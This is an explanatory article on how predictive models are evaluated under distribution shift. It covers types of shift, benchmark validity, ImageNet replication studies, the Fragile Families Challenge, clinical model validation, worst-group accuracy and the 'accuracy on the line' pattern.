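# Defining and measuring the success of predictive models under distribution shift

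## Models, data distributions and the ways data can shift

A predictive model is a rule that uses the recorded facts about a case to guess an unrecorded one, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. People build a model from past cases with known outcomes, test it on other past cases, and then use it on new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data they build or test the model on and the data they use it on. Some shift is normal, since seasons change and laws differ between states. The usual evidence that a model works comes entirely from the old data, so how well that evidence applies to new data depends on how the new data differ.

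### Loss, expected error and the holdout estimate

Write $X$ for the inputs (the recorded facts), $Y$ for the outcome and $f$ for the model, so that $f(x)$ is the model's output for a case with inputs $x$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The simplest is the 0-1 error:

$$\ell(f(x),y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq y\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)=y\end{cases}$$

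Its average over many cases is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

Many models return a probability instead of an answer. For an event that either happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), a common loss is then the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and $y$. The average of that loss over $n$ forecasts is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

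Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for fellow meteorologists, who had disagreed for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Lower Brier scores are better. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The score also separates models that the 0-1 error treats as equal. If one model always gives 51% to the outcome that occurs and another always gives it 99%, neither makes an error when the likelier outcome counts as the prediction, but their Brier scores are 0.2401 and 0.0001. The score depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

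A user wants to know how large the loss will be on cases still to come. Let $P$ be a distribution over pairs $(X,Y)$, that is, a full specification of how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up. The expected error of $f$ is the average loss over the whole of $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Nobody observes the whole of $P$, so the standard approach is the holdout method, in which researchers set aside $n$ cases before building the model and then average its loss over those cases.

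$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives conditions that together make this average a sound estimate of $R_P(f)$. The held-out cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them for the purpose. If a model errs on 10 of 100 held-out cases, a rough 95% interval for its expected error runs from 4% to 16%. With 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, the interval narrows to 9.4% to 10.6%.

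Evaluators can easily break the independence condition without noticing when they reuse held-out cases. If 100 "models" answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the luckiest will get about 62 right. Anyone who picks that one and reports 62% accuracy has in effect fitted the model to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some reuse need not invalidate the estimate, but the guaranteed margin of error can become much wider, so the evaluator needs more cases. Independent draws are also not always necessary. A random sample from an actual population may be enough, and for a series of observations over time, it may be enough that the statistical behaviour of the series stays constant.

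### Source and target

A sound holdout estimate applies only to $P$. When people use the model on cases from another distribution $Q$, the error that matters is $R_Q(f)$, which has the same formula with $Q$ in place of $P$. $P$ is called the source distribution and $Q$ the target distribution. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, which was a correct figure for that state, but 61% in Maryland.

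Without some assumption about what $P$ and $Q$ have in common, the source data put no limit on $R_Q(f)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example for a yes-or-no outcome, in which the input distribution stays the same but $Q(y\mid x)=1-P(y\mid x)$. A model with 5% error on the source then has 95% error on the target. The named kinds of shift are best read as assumptions that rule out such cases, each by holding some part of the distribution fixed.

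### Two factorings and three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcome splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first factoring describes drawing the inputs and then an outcome given those inputs, while the second describes drawing the outcome and then inputs given that outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that the first is convenient when the inputs cause the outcome, and the second when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Changing one factor at a time gives the standard categories of shift.

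**Covariate shift** replaces $P(X)$ and keeps $P(Y\mid X)$:

$$Q(X,Y)=Q(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain or snow changes how the images look but not what counts as a car. The detector can still fail in these conditions because its training data didn't include them. If $f$ matched the true $P(Y\mid X)$ at every possible input, covariate shift would give no reason to change it, but real models come close to that only where the source data were plentiful.

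**Label shift** replaces $P(Y)$ and keeps $P(X\mid Y)$:

$$Q(X,Y)=Q(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and finds in January that the model flags 5%. Pneumonia has become more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray. What does change is the meaning of a symptom. Let the only input be a cough, and suppose (the rates are invented) that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.8%. When 5% have it, the probability is 30%. In general, label shift multiplies the odds of the outcome by one constant, whatever the inputs:

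$$\frac{Q(Y{=}1\mid x)}{Q(Y{=}0\mid x)}=\frac{P(Y{=}1\mid x)}{P(Y{=}0\mid x)}\times\frac{Q(Y{=}1)/Q(Y{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1)/P(Y{=}0)}$$

In the example the constant is about 53, so if a model returns August's probabilities in January, they will be far too low for every patient about whom there is any doubt.

**Concept shift** is a change in how $Y$ depends on $X$. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries, for which eligibility rules differ from state to state. Two households with the same income and number of children can therefore differ in whether they receive the benefit, only because they live in different states.

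Label shift can also change $P(Y\mid X)$, so González and colleagues distinguish it from concept shift by requiring that $P(X\mid Y)$ stay fixed under label shift and change under concept shift. Covariate and label shift can overlap too. If the inputs fully determine the outcome, $P(Y\mid X)$ is 0 or 1 everywhere, and a change in how common the outcome is cannot alter it. A change in $P(Y)$ then satisfies both definitions, and González and colleagues have to exclude the overlap by stipulation. The terminology is also inconsistent. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, and Barboza and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution.

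### Mixtures, and variables nobody recorded

Real shifts seldom change only one factor. In winter, a hospital sees more pneumonia and older patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers a family of such combined shifts, in which the ratio of $Q$ to $P$ at each point is a function of $x$ alone times a function of $y$ alone. Covariate shift and label shift are the special cases in which one of the functions is constant, and any sequence of the two also belongs to the family. Many concept shifts fall outside it, because every shift in the family multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same constant for all inputs. When a state raises the income limit for food stamps, for example, the odds change only for households between the old limit and the new one.

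The kinds of shift are hard to tell apart while the new outcomes are unknown. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which credits Shimodaira with introducing covariate shift in 2000, points out that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. In the invented cough example, about 10.1% of patients cough in August and 13.5% in January. If this is label shift, 5% of January's patients have pneumonia. If the extra coughs are instead due to a cold and $P(Y\mid X)$ has not changed, only 0.13% do. The two explanations fit the same cough rates, but their pneumonia rates differ by a factor of about 40.

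The right label also depends on which variables somebody wrote down. Let $U$ be a cause of the outcome that is missing from the records. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X)$$

and the left side can change merely because $P(u\mid X)$ does, with $P(Y\mid X,U)$ fixed throughout. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients, in data with no record of how sick each patient was. If the clinic begins to receive sicker people, the recovery rate among treated patients can change even though the treatment works exactly as well as before at each level of severity. With severity missing, this is concept shift. Add severity to the inputs and the same change is covariate shift, because the mix of patients is different and the recovery rate for each combination of treatment and severity is not.

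*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of nearly this kind. A model was trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then applied to Puerto Rico. With the dataset's nine original features, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. The relation between features and income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered in those jobs, so they added a variable on English proficiency from the census database. Accuracy was then 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. This is one example, chosen after looking at the data, but it fits the formula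 well. Much of the apparent difference in the relation between people's circumstances and their income came from a difference in the population's English proficiency, which the original features did not record. Liu and colleagues expect less of this with photographs, because human labellers produce $Y$ by looking at $X$, so little that bears on the label is missing from the picture.

When the missing variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, a change in it can produce covariate, label and concept shift together. Reddy and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in tabular data. They estimated each kind of shift in eight real datasets using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the origin of a case reduces uncertainty about its inputs or outcome, and is zero when nothing differs. Every estimate was above zero. However, seven of the eight concept-shift estimates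 are near 2, which is too high because a yes-or-no outcome cannot share more than one bit of information with anything. An estimate above zero is therefore weaker evidence of concept shift than it seems. Cases like Puerto Rico, where recording one more variable changed the apparent shift, are better evidence that real shifts are mixtures.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and on 30% of hard ones, and that 80% of the source cases are easy. Its expected error on the source is

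$$0.8\times 5\%+0.2\times 30\%=10\%$$

In the target only half the cases are easy. If nothing else changes, the error there is

$$0.5\times 5\%+0.5\times 30\%=17.5\%$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* classifies this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their weights change. If the inputs reveal which group a case belongs to, the change is a covariate shift. If they don't, it can show up as concept shift, as it did with the unrecorded severity of disease.

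Now let something else change as well, so that in the target the model errs on 15% of easy cases instead of 5%. The error on hard cases stays at 30%, and the total becomes

$$0.5\times 15\%+0.5\times 30\%=22.5\%$$

| | Share of easy cases | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Target, new mix only | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
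| Target, both changes | 50% | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

Only the first and last rows describe data that anyone could collect. The middle row is calculated for a hypothetical population, and dividing the 12.5-point rise between the two changes requires choosing which hypothetical population to use.

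## What it means to say that a model succeeded

The model in the last example errs on 10% of the source cases and, after both changes, on 22.5% of the target cases, so whether it "works" depends on the population. It can also depend on how we measure its errors, what we compare it with and what we want to use it for, so a claim that the model works is incomplete without all four.

### Population, metric, baseline and use

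*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster et al., 2023) describes a deep learning model that looks for fractures in hip X-rays. On a random test set from the hospitals that supplied its training data, the model had an AUC of 0.78. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from differences in who was scanned, where, and how urgently. The model may still do well in hospitals that work the same way, but there is little reason to expect it to do well elsewhere.

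Whether a model succeeded also depends on the metric. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, it continued to rank patients well by risk, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85. But by the end of that period it greatly overestimated mortality, with an average predicted risk of 7.6% when only 2.8% of patients died.

A score also needs a baseline. The Fragile Families Challenge was a 2017 competition to predict how American children and their families were doing when the children were 15. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that the training data had an eviction rate of 6% and a layoff rate of 21%. A model that always answers "no eviction" would therefore be right about 94% of the time. The Brier score of a constant forecast also depends on how common the outcome is. Giving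 every family a 6% chance of eviction yields a score of about 0.056, and giving every family a 21% chance of a layoff yields about 0.166. So a model with a Brier score of 0.10 would be 40% better than the constant forecast for layoffs and 77% worse than it for evictions.

A model can support good decisions at one threshold while its probabilities are wrong elsewhere, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Suppose a doctor suggests a biopsy to every patient whose risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%, and an invented model doubles every risk. It returns 8% for patients whose true risk is 4%, and 60% for patients whose true risk is 30%. Both groups get the right advice, but the estimates are too inaccurate to give to patients. If the doctor lowered the threshold to 5%, the first group would be wrongly advised to have biopsies.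 Flores, Smith and colleagues also object to plain accuracy because it treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally harmful, which they seldom are in medicine.

### Five inferences from a benchmark score

Freiesleben and Zezulka give a more systematic account of what has to be added to a score before it supports a claim. They discuss benchmarks, meaning prediction problems with a standard dataset, a metric and a public ranking of models, and they treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a school exam. From the theory of educational testing they take the idea that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score. If $M$ is the set of measured scores and $I$ is the conclusion, the argument needs further assumptions $A$:

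$$M\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of conclusion and give conditions for each.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model's expected error (or its rank) on the benchmark's own distribution is close to the measured one | The test cases are independent of the model, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
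| Extrapolation | The error or rank is similar on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and distributions; the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | The error or rank holds for the task that the benchmarks stand for | The prediction problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects performance at it |
| Predictability | The best error that any model reached is the best possible | The models are diverse and the dataset large; the data include the relevant features |
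| Decision | People should use a certain decision rule, based on the score, for a certain purpose | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across subgroups, and has no harmful systemic effects |

Generalisation is the holdout estimate and concerns only the source distribution $P$. Extrapolation introduces the target distribution $Q$. Its first condition, robust performance on other data, nearly restates the conclusion, and the most direct way to support it is to test the model on such data. The evidence for conceptualisation consists mostly of arguments about what the task is.

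The decision inference is the easiest to skip without noticing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer whose model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence and rejects the application. But how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs they can get, so an accurate forecast of retention does not measure diligence. It also does not show that rejecting such applicants improves anything, and a model that predicts well can even do harm.

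To test a claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka first state the intended conclusion exactly and list conditions under which it would follow. They then collect evidence for and against each condition and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The narrower conclusion can be tested in the same way. Their conditions are sufficient but need not be necessary, so if one fails, the argument no longer establishes the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

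### ImageNet and progress in image classification

The first case is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate in its yearly competition fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. That conclusion depends on the first three inferences in the table.

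For years researchers had compared their models on the same test images, so they might have fitted their methods to those images without meaning to. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for this with a new set of 10,000 images. The photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid workers did almost the same labelling task. Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

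Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point. Fitting to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation, because each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If such fitting were the cause, it should have affected later models most, since they came after more rounds of tuning, and their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues admit that fitting could still have caused the same loss for every model, but they think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

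Recht and colleagues had good evidence that small choices in building a test set could change a model's measured accuracy. They made three test sets from one pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. Workers saw grids of photographs and ticked those that showed a given class, and the share of workers who ticked an image is its selection frequency. The test set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 was closest to the original ImageNet, yet accuracy on it was about 12 points lower than on the original. Accuracy was about 3 points lower on the set with an average of 0.85, and 2 points higher on the set with an average of 0.93.

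*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, but most of the Flickr pool was unfiltered. A Flickr photograph that eight out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to owe its score to chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from an unintended bias in how the new images were chosen. The drop still occurred on correctly labelled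 photographs of the same classes, which shows that a small change in the source of the images can be enough to make an absolute accuracy figure stop applying.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the classes are weighted. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, made a dataset called LAIONet by searching the captions of 400 million web images for ImageNet's classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every class counted equally. Weighting each class by how common it was in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, although the images and the models' predictions were the same.

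Of these datasets, the one Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built in *ImageNot* differs most from ImageNet. It is the same size but shares none of ImageNet's classes, and no human checked the labels. They took nine network designs from the ImageNet years and trained each from scratch on the new data. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, against 57% to 85% on ImageNet, yet the nine designs came out in the same order, and their improvements over AlexNet were in nearly the same proportions. This is a different kind of stability from the one Recht and colleagues found, because they tested finished models on new images, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether the designs that do better when trained on one dataset also do better when trained on another. Each design had the same tuning budget, which matters because newer models often differ from older ones in more than their design. König, Pawelczyk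 and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, warn that architecture may not be the reason newer models do better, since training data have changed over the same years.

Other studies provide evidence against stable rankings. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further for six practical tasks, such as spotting leaf disease or sorting satellite images. Among models above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in that accuracy corresponded to less than half a point of improvement on four of the six tasks. The models still had room to improve. On a test of eye disease in diabetics, the winning competition entry scored 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians, while two ImageNet networks scored 0.896 and 0.890 even after extra data and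 tuning. The deeper of the two had better ImageNet accuracy but the lower score on this test. *LOVM* (2023) likewise found that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy, which gives the same order for every dataset, misses changes in order between datasets. Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to performance on other collections of web images, but a poorer guide for images that people gathered for a particular job. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in other ways, but it is also a collection of web images.

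Labels are a further complication. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels, while the dataset allows only one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against better labels. The old and new accuracies rose together among the weaker half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the stronger half, and several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did. Models this accurate can be marked wrong for correct answers. Test sets of "hard" images are more prone to this problem. The images in ImageNet-Hard were chosen by using an existing model to find ones that such models get wrong, which can also select images whose labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human annotators' judgements that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong.

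Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute error rates on other image problems, but they consider the claim that the scores predict how models rank well supported. The results from practical datasets suggest limiting that claim to large differences between models and to images that resemble those on the web.

### When a low score means that an outcome is unpredictable

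In the Fragile Families Challenge the scores were uniformly poor, and the question was whether life outcomes are simply hard to predict. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. Research teams submitted 160 models for six outcomes at age 15. The organisers scored them by

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}}=1-\frac{\sum_i\,(y_i-f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i\,(y_i-\bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

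where $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting that average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Because the errors are squared, even these numbers flatter the models a little. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error (the root mean square) was 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and a score of 0.03 means that it was 1.5% smaller.

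Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Irreducible error arises because children with identical survey answers still get different grades, and learning error arises because the model has not found the true average grade for each set of answers. A test score measures only the sum of the two errors. If the best model scores 0.19, irreducible error can make up at most about 81% of the variation in grades, but it could be far less, with learning error making up the rest of that 81%. So a low score alone does not show that an outcome is unpredictable, even from the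 same data.

Concluding that there was little more to predict requires evidence that learning error is small. The 160 submissions provide some, because they covered most of the methods available at the time and none did well. The dataset is too small to provide more. For grades, there were 2,121 training cases and 12,942 features, which would allow $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones, either because there was little more to find or because there were too few families for the complex models to learn from.

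The other part of the error is irreducible only for a given set of features and a given gap in time. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, most of them chosen because the best model's predictions of the child's grades were far off. One girl's father died after the last survey that the models could use, and her schoolwork collapsed. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 (on a scale from 1 to 4) reported 1.75 after a term of online school in the basement, where he played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. Other causes were already present but missing from the data. One girl with an unstable home did much better than predicted, and she had a neighbour who got her ready for school each morning and grandparents who took her in. Another girl was physically fighting with her mother, but the lowest answer the survey offered for their relationship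 was "not very close", which she chose.

A surprising result is easy to explain afterwards, so as a precaution Lundberg and colleagues kept the predicted and actual grades from the main interviewer. The interviews still cannot show how often the kinds of events described in them leave grades unchanged. The stories suggested adding still more features, rather than a short list of questions that would have fixed the predictions, and more features make learning harder with so few families.

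Results from other data suggest that some life outcomes are easier to predict than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which models scored 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages, but total income and employment were still hard to predict. Other kinds of data may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports useful predictions from essays, rather than survey answers, by people born in Britain in 1958. Neither result concerns the grades of poor urban American teenagers. Both are therefore stronger evidence against the general claim that life outcomes are unpredictable than against Freiesleben and Zezulka's narrower conclusion that, with the data usually available, predictions of individual life outcomes will often beat chance but will very probably remain poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

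### Whether a stable ranking is enough

The Challenge also shows that a ranking is unreliable when the top models perform similarly and there are too few test cases to separate them. When its organisers redrew the test set at random from the same families, the model that best predicted grades changed more than half the time. This doesn't affect the conclusion that all the models were poor, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to pick the best one.

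Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark's main function should be to provide rankings where these are stable. Someone deciding which network design to develop further needs to know which is better, and whether the better one scores 60% or 85% makes little difference. On this view, the ImageNet researchers were not misled, because the designs they favoured would also have won on a very different dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt apply the argument only to benchmarks as a tool for advancing research, not to measuring what a model can do.

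A hospital needs to know a model's absolute performance, meaning how many of its own patients the model will misjudge, because even the best of several models may be worse than using none. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no clinical model is ever truly validated, because patients and ways of measuring them differ between hospitals and change over time. They cite a model of the risk of death from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, but the 95% range for a new group, such as the patients of a hospital adopting the model, was 0.23 to 1.89.

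Collins (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complains that "validation" has no settled meaning and that people wrongly take it to mean a model is approved for clinical use. For example, in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for patients with an infection from dialysis, 14% of the models had any external validation under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. None had been tested on future patients. Collins recommends evaluating a model in the populations and settings where people intend to use it, which is known as targeted validation.

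Taken literally, "never truly validated" sets a standard that no evidence could meet, since there is always another hospital and another year. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring. In practice, they ask for a local check before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring afterwards. They quote a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At the death rate of 2.8% in the heart surgery data, 100 deaths means about 3,600 operations, which is more than many hospitals could collect before the results were out of date. Those hospitals will have to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere, so it matters how similar the other places are to their own.

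### Average and worst-group success

Even a correct ranking of models can depend on the population. The model from the earlier example errs on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, while a second model errs on 12% of easy cases and 14% of hard ones, so which has the lower overall error rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases.

| | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Total error, 80% easy | Total error, 50% easy |
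|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Second model | 12% | 14% | 12.4% | 13% |

The first model has lower error than the second at the source mix but higher error at the even mix. The order reverses when the share of easy cases falls below about 70%, although each model's error on easy and on hard cases stays the same. If one model had the lower error in both groups, no change of mix could reverse the order. The ImageNet models roughly fit this description. Those that did better on the easiest of the three recreated test sets also tended to do better on the hardest, which is part of a wider pattern called accuracy on the line. The stability of a ranking therefore depends on the models being compared as much as on the benchmark, and it can fail for a new model that trades one kind of error for another.

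One response is to report the worst group alongside the average. For groups $g$, worst-group accuracy is

$$\min_g\ \text{accuracy}_g$$

which is 70% for the first model and 86% for the second. As long as the error within each group stays the same, a model's total error cannot exceed its error on its worst group, whatever the mix, and this is the simplest form of a worst-case guarantee. It also bears on the condition that a decision rule be fair across subgroups, since an average can look good while one group gets most of the mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka expect predictions of life outcomes to have large subgroups for which the models are consistently poor.

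If 90% of the target cases are easy, the second model errs on 12.2% of all target cases and the first on 7.5%, so choosing the second for its worst-group accuracy adds nearly five errors per hundred cases. Worst-group accuracy is also harder to measure. With 100 test cases at the source mix, only 20 are hard, and an observed error of 30% among 20 cases has a margin of about 20 points either way. Picking the worst of many groups also makes a model seem worse than it is, because chance raises the observed error in some groups. If a model's true error is 10% in each of ten groups, and the test has 100 cases from each, the worst group will show an error of about 15% on average. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires defining the groups and recording which cases belong to each.

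Which model is better at the source mix also depends on how much each kind of error matters. If an error on an easy case counts as 1 and an error on a hard case counts as $k$, the first model's weighted error per hundred cases is $4+6k$ and the second's is $9.6+2.8k$. The second model is better when $k$ is above 1.75. If the hard cases are patients for whom a missed diagnosis is twice as harmful, a hospital with the source mix of patients should prefer the second model, even though it makes more errors.

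## Does accuracy on familiar data carry over to new data?

A model that is more accurate than another on source data can be less accurate on target data, as the invented models with easy and hard cases showed. This may be rare among real models. Every model was less accurate on the recreated ImageNet test set, but their ranking by accuracy hardly changed. If that pattern is general, people can choose the model with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on held-out source data, and expect it to have the highest out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy too.

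### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the source, measured each model's ID and OOD accuracy, and plotted one against the other. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. The pairs included CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and recreations of it, satellite images from earlier and later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

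Before plotting, they applied the probit transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where one more point of accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. On the new scale, most of the plots were close to a straight line:

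$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q(f))\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P(f))+b$$

This pattern is called accuracy on the line. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on one of the recreated test sets, 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models and 0.984 for 162 satellite models. Making a network larger, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved it along the line. Some methods for estimating accuracy without new labels build on a version of this pattern.

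Miller and colleagues also give a simple case in which a line has to appear. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the inputs be a point in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift replace $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting gives

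$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on the classifier, but a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The derivation assumes the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift pushes against the features that the more accurate classifiers use most, the second term can be large and the line can bend or even turn downwards.

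Under some real shifts, ID accuracy and accuracy on new data have no clear linear relationship. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship ($R^2$ of 0.44), but noise with the same covariance as the images largely restored it (0.93), as the Gaussian theory predicts. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

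### Distance above the line

The line provides a baseline for judging robustness. If a new training method raises OOD accuracy only by raising ID accuracy, any other improvement in ID accuracy would probably have done the same. Effective robustness is the part of OOD accuracy that the line does not predict:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P(f))+b\big)$$

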